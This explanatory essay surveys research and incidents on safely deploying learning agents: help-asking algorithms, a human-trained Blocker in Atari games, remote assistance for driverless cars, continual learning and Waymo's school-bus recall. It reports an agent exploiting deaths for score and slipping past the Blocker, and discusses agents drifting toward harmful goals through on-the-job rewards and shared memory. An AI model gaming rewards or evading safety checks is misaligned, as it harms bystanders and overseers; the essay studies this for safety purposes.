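The agent in the 2024 paper only has to avoid catastrophe and gets no credit for moving boxes. The comparison with the mentor uses the situations that the agent itself encounters. The paper left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward when its actions have permanent effects and it gets only one attempt.

The 2025 paper proves that it can, under similar assumptions. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. An agent that takes the wrong action in the "Heaven or Hell" problem therefore loses reward at every later step, instead of getting credit for making the best of Hell. The proof has three stages:

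- It converts an algorithm that always hears the right answer into one that hears it only after asking.
- It adds the check for unfamiliar situations, which makes the algorithm avoid catastrophe.
- It shows that any algorithm with a general guarantee of avoiding catastrophe also earns nearly as much as the mentor. The agent can lose reward by reaching worse situations than the mentor would or by acting worse in them, and the guarantee limits both losses.

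The number of questions grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, an agent would ask in about 3% of its first million steps with one dimension and about 53% with ten. With ten dimensions, the share would fall to 10% only after 10²² steps. Plaut and colleagues accept that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest starting it with existing data, so that it doesn't have to ask about every kind of situation.

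Later work from the same group addresses two of the remaining difficulties. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, built a set of test environments for agents that must decide when to hand control to an expert they had not interacted with during training. Liaw and Plaut designed their abstaining agent partly because it may be impractical to have a human supervisor for every deployed system, and because an agent may have to stay safe by itself until help arrives.

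*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a design that needs no measure of distance. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but initially assigns some probability to a huge loss, −L. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. If even its best plan has a predicted value of −1 or less, it hands control to a mentor. With L = 100, a 2% chance of permanent loss would be enough to trigger this. The agent also follows a mentor for randomly timed periods to learn from it. The probability of starting one at step t is t^(−1/3), which is 1% at step one million.

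Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor almost all the time. They also prove that its own planning will never cause an event that a sufficiently short program could detect unless a mentor has already caused it. However, no computer could carry out the agent's calculations exactly.

### A person who blocks dangerous actions

Ebtekar and Cohen's mentors only need to know something safe to do. In an earlier experiment, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person had to recognise every dangerous action before it happened. One of the researchers watched every frame as agents trained on three Atari games. Whenever an agent was about to do something catastrophic, the researcher blocked the action and the agent received a penalty. The team then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and it took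 over from the person.

The researchers chose catastrophes that a player could still avoid at the last moment. The catastrophe was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. After about four and a half hours of human oversight, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well.

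Oversight worked less well in Road Runner, where an agent can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level than by learning the second. The first Blocker worked for 16 million frames, until the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it, a position that the Blocker apparently did not classify as dangerous. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the Blocker, which cut deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The agent still died, but at a fiftieth of the rate without oversight.

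The agents also kept attempting actions that had always brought a penalty. After mastering Pong, the agent still tried to enter the forbidden zone about once in 80 games. The attempts stopped when Saunders and colleagues ended its training and made it always choose its most probable action. When it chose this way but continued training, the attempts became more frequent, so random choice was not the main cause. They concluded that the network was repeatedly forgetting the danger, as Lipton and colleagues' deep Q-networks had. A comparison agent that received penalties but had no Blocker never stopped causing catastrophes. The protection therefore has to stay in place while the agent is still learning.

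Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour by multiplying the time a person takes per observation, the number of observations per catastrophic one, and the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. For Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about four and a half hours. If the agent had already known how to avoid the zone, only one observation in 100,000 would have been catastrophic, and the labour would have risen to 110 days.

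A robot in the running example takes 72 million steps between encounters. At 0.8 seconds a step, a person would need about 219 years to watch it through 120 encounters. Watching every step is practical only when danger is frequent, so for rare dangers the agent has to decide when to call someone.

### What happens when driverless cars ask

When a driverless vehicle meets something ambiguous, it sends a question to a remote assistant, and its own software decides whether to follow the advice. US Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies in February 2026, and they described in letters to him what their vehicles do while waiting for an answer. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, requires a truck to stay safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Motional wrote that its cars usually ask while stationary or moving very slowly.

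The companies publish more about network delays than about how long people take to answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports average one-way delays between vehicle and assistant of about 100 to 300 milliseconds, with worst cases of 333 and 500 milliseconds given by two companies. Waymo's *Advice, not control* gives a median of about 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad.

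But advice takes time, because the signal has to travel both ways and a person has to understand the scene. Waymo says in its letter that the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds", but gives no number. It also says that the car resolves most of its requests before an answer arrives, and that remote assistance is not meant for avoiding collisions.

Averages also don't show what happens when many vehicles need help at once. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. That can work if cars seldom request help and their requests come at different times. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested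 confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the surge in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A disaster can therefore increase the number of questions while cutting off contact with the people who answer them. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights were out.

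A company can estimate in advance how long its robots would wait for answers if many asked at once. Suppose the 1,000 robots in the running example each ask a question every ten hours, and an assistant takes two minutes to answer. The fleet asks 100 questions an hour, which four assistants can just about handle. If a power cut makes 500 robots ask at the same time, the last one waits more than four hours.

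Mentors can also be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. All seven companies had assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office cites this case as a reason to doubt it.

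In the theory, this would not count as a failure, because regret measures how much worse the agent does than its mentor, and an agent that copies its mentor's mistake has no regret. The 2024 algorithm might record the answer and reuse it for similar buses without asking again. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications without one.

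Even so, help from a person can reduce the need for help later. Motional's training data includes plans that its assistants have reviewed. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. Motional attributes the change to better lane changes and avoidance manoeuvres. But these figures are shares, not counts, and none of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles ask for help.

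### When there is time to ask

Asking can prevent harm only if

time to harm > time to notice + time to ask + time to receive an answer + time to act on it.

The theory omits this condition because the mentor in it answers instantly. The table shows how far ahead a car would have to detect an obstacle if it kept its speed while waiting for advice to stop. The distances are for a car that takes one second to notice the obstacle and slows by 7 metres per second every second once it brakes. The answer times are invented.

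| Speed | Brakes without asking | Answer takes 5 seconds | Answer takes 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 8 m | 36 m | 174 m |
| 50 km/h | 28 m | 97 m | 444 m |
| 100 km/h | 83 m | 222 m | 916 m |

Maguire and colleagues' simulated car detected obstacles about eight metres away, so it had no time to ask anyone. A car that can stop safely should stop before asking, to give itself more time. The developer should also base this calculation on a slow response time, such as one that only 1% of answers exceed, because the average is little help in predicting the wait on a day like the one in San Francisco.

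The condition cannot hold if the agent doesn't notice the danger. The theorems assume that the agent can measure exactly how unfamiliar a situation is, which real detectors cannot do. Saunders and colleagues had already pointed out that a system that decides when to call a person must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

Suppose the robots in the running example notice the hazard in 90% of encounters, get an answer in time in 90% of those cases, and 99% of those answers are right. Help then works in about 80% of encounters. If it prevents all harm whenever it works, and the chance of harm is 5% in each of the other encounters, the expected number of harmful encounters in the interim period falls from 21.8 to 4.3. If the robots notice the hazard only half the time, the number is 12.1, and even a mentor who always answered correctly and at once could lower it only to 10.9.

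## Updating the agent and checking that it has learned

A fleet's stored encounters and its supervisors' answers protect nobody until they change the policy that the robots run. The robots can update the policy themselves while they work, or a developer can collect their data, retrain the policy and release a new version. Updating during work is faster, but leaves little opportunity to test the new policy before the robots use it.

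### Who changes the policy

If the 1,000 robots in the running example updated themselves immediately instead of waiting 14 days for a release, they would avoid 336 unprepared encounters. At a 5% chance of harm per encounter, about 17 of those would have been harmful.

A bad update could cancel that benefit within a day. Suppose each robot passes a person once an hour, and the update that teaches it about wet floors also makes it hit one in every 1,000 people it passes. The fleet would then average one accident an hour, or 24 in the first day. A developer who tried the update on 20 robots first would expect about one accident every two days, and might avoid even those by testing with dummies. If the robots learned separately, a bad update would stay on one machine, but every robot would need its own 100 encounters with the hazard.

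Developers can also shorten the delay without giving up control. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that deployed agents should keep learning, citing Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests a programmer's next edit, as one example. Its developer releases new versions throughout the day, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release each model and collect data for the next. With this method, the tool showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

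Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so a two-hour cycle brings in about 33 million results. A poor suggestion wastes a moment of a programmer's time, and the developer soon finds out if a new version is worse. The robot fleet encounters its hazard only twice in two hours, so if a robot company used the same cycle, each update would be based on almost no new evidence about the hazard.

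### Why a fixed policy can become unsafe

Behdin and colleagues call fixed policies "not a viably safer alternative" to continued learning, because the world changes after even thorough tests. The agent's own actions can change it, conditions can drift, people can change what they want from the agent, and the agent can meet situations its training didn't cover. Even an industrial robot arm that repeats one movement becomes less accurate as its joints wear. In a simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a fixed policy failed as friction built up, while an agent that kept learning maintained its performance.

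A fixed policy therefore either gets worse or needs a person to step in, and Behdin and colleagues consider both to be safety risks. They recommend monitoring a learning agent continuously and keeping a fallback policy ready in case it behaves unexpectedly. Lyft took similar care in 2021 with an algorithm that matches drivers to passengers and learns from the results. Before using it everywhere, the company compared policies by alternating between them in live service. The new algorithm brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue, but its developers acknowledged that it is hard to trust an algorithm that can update itself.

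This is a good argument against fixing a policy forever, but a weaker one for letting an agent update itself without a developer's approval. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is also a way of learning, but they object that people then decide when and how the policy changes, which limits the agent to what people know. For a dangerous machine, that decision also gives people a chance to test the change. The gains at Cursor and Lyft were in accepted suggestions and revenue, and a bad suggestion or a slow pickup does far less damage than a collision.

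The paper also limits its claim to agents that still receive a trustworthy reward after deployment. A warehouse robot can count its deliveries reliably, but it may receive no penalty when it forces a worker to jump aside.

### How learning on the job can change an agent's goals

The post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses language-model agents whose rewards at work differ from what the developer wants. Before releasing an agent, a company can choose training tasks that avoid teaching it bad habits, but after release the agent learns from whatever is rewarded on the job. The post compares this with people whose rewards depend on billable hours, who can become less honest about how they spend their time. By the same reasoning, a robot rewarded for deliveries could learn to squeeze past workers, because this saves a few seconds each time and seldom has bad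 consequences.

An agent's goals might also change if it resolves a conflict between them by ranking one above the others. A lasting memory would preserve that ranking, and agents that share a memory could then pass the new goal on to each other, just as they would pass on a note about ice.

Any such change would make earlier safety work less useful. Developers can test a new model in thousands of scenarios, but after months of use its memories may make it behave differently. Recreating months of realistic memories for a test is probably impractical. Removing dangerous information from the training data would also achieve less, because the agent could learn it while working.

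The post supports these predictions mainly with analogies and reports no measurements of goals changing in deployed agents. It also mentions benefits, such as quick retraining when an agent misbehaves in a new situation. The risk depends on the kind of update. Unlimited changes to a network's parameters can take an agent far from the version its developers tested and are harder to interpret than text notes.

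The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Behdin and colleagues assume that the reward is trustworthy, while the post is about jobs where it isn't. For a dangerous machine, a reasonable compromise is to let it add restrictions by itself but not remove them. After a slip, a robot could immediately ban itself from the ramp and send a note to the rest of the fleet. Permission to cross wet ramps again would come only with a tested release. Someone should still review the bans, since needless ones can block work or cause accidents, but the review can come a few hours later.

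### Limiting what an update can change

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) lets an agent keep learning without losing the safety it already has. The method starts with a list of the unsafe actions in every state of the original task. A policy counts as safe if its most probable action in each state is not listed as unsafe there. The method then finds a region of parameter values in which every policy is safe in this sense, and keeps all later training inside that region.

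The program finds the region using the total probability of the safe actions, because it needs a measure of safety that changes smoothly with the parameters. Suppose a state has k safe actions and their probabilities add up to more than k/(k + 1). Their average probability is then above 1/(k + 1), so the most probable safe action is also above 1/(k + 1). The unsafe actions together have less than 1/(k + 1), so none of them is the most probable action. With three safe actions and one unsafe one, the safe actions need a total probability above 75% to guarantee this.

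The region is a box around the original parameters. One parameter might vary by 0.05 in either direction and another by 0.3. To check a box, the program passes these ranges through the network layer by layer and calculates a lower limit on the total probability of the safe actions. Because the calculation overestimates how much the network's outputs can vary, any box that passes is safe, but some safe boxes fail. The program looks for the largest box that passes. Later training uses PPO, and whenever an update pushes a parameter out of the box, the program moves it back to the nearest edge. EWC sets no hard limit, so a large enough reward can outweigh its penalty.

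Anisimov and colleagues tested the method in Frozen Lake, a small grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. After the agent had learned one layout, they moved the holes and continued training. The table gives averages over ten runs. A risky state is one where at least one action is unsafe.

| Later training | Original layout: safe choices in risky states | Original layout: episodes without a fall | Original layout: goal reached | New layout: goal reached |
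|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without limits | 88% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| PPO with EWC | 94% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

With EWC, agents chose safely in 94% of the risky states but still fell in 40% of episodes. In a second game, agents had to collect apples and avoid poisoned ones. After training with PPO alone or with EWC, they collected no poisoned apples when they returned to the original task. They would still have chosen wrongly in about 7% of the risky states, but their usual routes didn't pass through those states. A test that follows only a robot's usual routes would miss the same kind of fault.

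The certificate covers only the original task. In Frozen Lake, the list of unsafe actions covered the old holes but not the new ones, which the agent had to discover by trial and error. It learned to avoid them, but the method did not guarantee this or limit the number of falls. A warehouse robot trained with SafeAdapt could stay clear of a known stairwell while it learned about ice, but the certificate would not protect it from the ice. If the engineers had listed driving across a ramp as safe and the ramp then froze, that action would still count as safe under the certificate.

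The box may also contain no policy that handles the new danger well. On larger versions of Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt kept its perfect safety record on the original layout, but its performance on the new layout dropped modestly on the 8 by 8 grid. The method also needs a finite set of states that a program can go through one by one, so it can't use raw camera images.

SafeAdapt could be more useful after the agent has learned to handle the danger. Once a robot handles ice reliably and engineers can list the actions that are unsafe there, they could calculate a new box that accounts for those actions, so that later training could not undo what the robot has learned.

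### How many clean encounters are enough

Before protecting a lesson in this way, the engineers need to know that the robot has learned it. Suppose that a new policy fails with probability p at each encounter and that the encounters are independent. The chance of n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a given p makes this chance less than 5%, a tester who sees n clean encounters can reject that p as too high. The largest p that the tester cannot reject satisfies

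(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 100 encounters without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3%. The true rate may be 2% or zero, but if it were above 3%, 100 encounters without a failure would be unlikely.

The table shows how many clean encounters would rule out a given failure rate, calculated with the exact equation. The fleet in the running example meets its hazard once an hour.

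| Failure rate to rule out | Clean encounters needed | Time for the fleet to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 2.5 days |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 125 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3.4 years |

The fleet learns to handle the hazard in 100 hours, but needs about 3,000 hours to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 encounters, assuming it never fails during the test. With one failure, showing this would take about 4,740 encounters, and with two failures about 6,300.

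A policy has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a failure. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. Submitting new versions until one passes weakens the test. If ten versions each have a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them will pass.

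The company doesn't have to keep its interim policy for all 125 days, because replacing a poor policy takes much less evidence than concluding that the robots have learned the danger. If the interim policy causes harm in 5% of encounters, it would cause harm in about 150 of the next 3,000. After 59 clean encounters in a trial, the new policy is probably safer than the interim one. The company could then release it in stages, keep the old safeguards in place and count the remaining encounters while the robots are in service.

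Testers can also stage encounters. If they wet a floor and send robots across it 30 times an hour, 3,000 crossings take 100 hours. But crossing the same puddle 3,000 times shows only that the robots can cross that puddle, so the tests need to vary the floor, load, speed and anything else that might matter in service.

The count is also wrong if the testers miss failures. A robot that slides a metre has failed, even if it hits nothing. Counting slides as well as injuries gives the testers an earlier warning.

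### Testing again after an update

A series of encounters without a failure is evidence about the policy that produced it. Later training can erase a skill or change how the robot uses it, so strictly speaking, the count of successful encounters restarts at zero with every new version. A company that releases a new policy every 14 days collects only 336 encounters with each version. If the robot handles all of them without a failure, the company can rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 110, but not one above 1 in 1,000. The company therefore has to stage or simulate most of its test encounters. It can keep a fixed set of them, including the accident that first revealed the hazard, and test every new version on that set before release.

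If robots update themselves after every encounter, 3,000 encounters without a failure may come from 3,000 slightly different policies. The 3/n rule then gives an upper bound on the average failure rate of those policies, but the latest one could be worse than average. One solution is to save the policy at regular intervals and test the saved copies. The post on continual learning suggests this for language-model agents but warns that it would take a lot of resources.

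Anisimov and colleagues point out that a shield can hide forgetting, because it blocks unsafe actions without restoring the policy's ability to avoid them. So testers should also run the policy in a simulator with the shield off.

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its driverless cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the change made this feature activate when it shouldn't. A car would stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, register itself as blocking the bus, and drive on before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. The fault appeared only with the August release, so testing the previous version would not have revealed it.

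The first event that Waymo later linked to the fault was on 22 September. On the same date in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it, near children getting off. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report about the Atlanta incident. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA notes that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and considers it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

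In October, Waymo's engineers found out why its cars were passing stopped school buses more often. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule. The company validated the fix, began installing it on 5 November and had it on every affected car by 17 November.

That was 56 days after the first known event. Waymo took 38 days to decide on the fix, another six to start installing it and another 12 to finish. At two million miles a week, its cars drove about 16 million miles during that time. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. Engineers diagnosed the fault and changed the software, and the cars didn't learn from the encounters themselves, so the case is an example of D but not of K.

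The school district in Austin, Texas, wanted Waymo to reduce the number of encounters in the meantime. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that on 20 November the district demanded that the cars stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon. The district had counted five violations since a letter from Waymo on 5 November. Installation of the fix began only that day, so some or all of the violations may have happened before it reached the cars involved. Topka, who heads NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, also asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating during those hours or planned to.

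Waymo refused to suspend service. In early December it announced a voluntary recall and said that its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the new software, so the recall did not change how they drove.

Waymo was more cautious about a different fault in 2026. After problems around construction zones, it restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes. It began updating the cars on 16 June and returning them to freeways on 25 June. California's freeway ban followed in November. A restriction like Waymo's reduces encounters before the fix, but it can't show that the fix works.

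### Incidents after the school-bus fix

By 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished installing the fix, the Austin school district had recorded the company's 20th citation of the school year, according to The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers*. The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, School Transportation News reports.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation with a *recall query*, which examines whether a recall solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of those Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

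*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report published in Claims Journal, gives six violations for Atlanta and 19 for Austin, fewer than the district's own count in January. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March". *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the reply and points out that a recall query is not a finding that the fix failed. NHTSA had not announced an outcome by early December.

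The statement that most incidents came after the fix doesn't show whether the cars became safer. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the query came almost a year later. Suppose there were 20 incidents before the fix and 30 after it. If the later ones were spread over 36 school weeks, the rate fell from 2.2 a week to 0.8. If they all happened in the 15 weeks before March, the rate barely changed, at 2 a week. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, so the public cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

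Even a weekly rate would be misleading if the number of cars or their routes changed. The useful figure is violations per stopped school bus the cars encountered. Interpreting Waymo's reply also requires knowing how many stopped buses its cars met. If they had met 300 since March without a violation, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1%. With 30,000, it would be 1 in 10,000. A record without citations is weaker evidence than either, because a car can pass a bus illegally without anyone reporting it.

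The incidents may also have different causes. The Austin car passed a school bus on 12 January, eight weeks after the fix, because a remote assistant gave a wrong answer. NTSB lists another incident two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route. The recall dealt with cars that decided on their own that they were in the way, so even a complete fix for that fault might not have prevented the 12 January incident. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered before and after it, how many they passed illegally, and why in each case.
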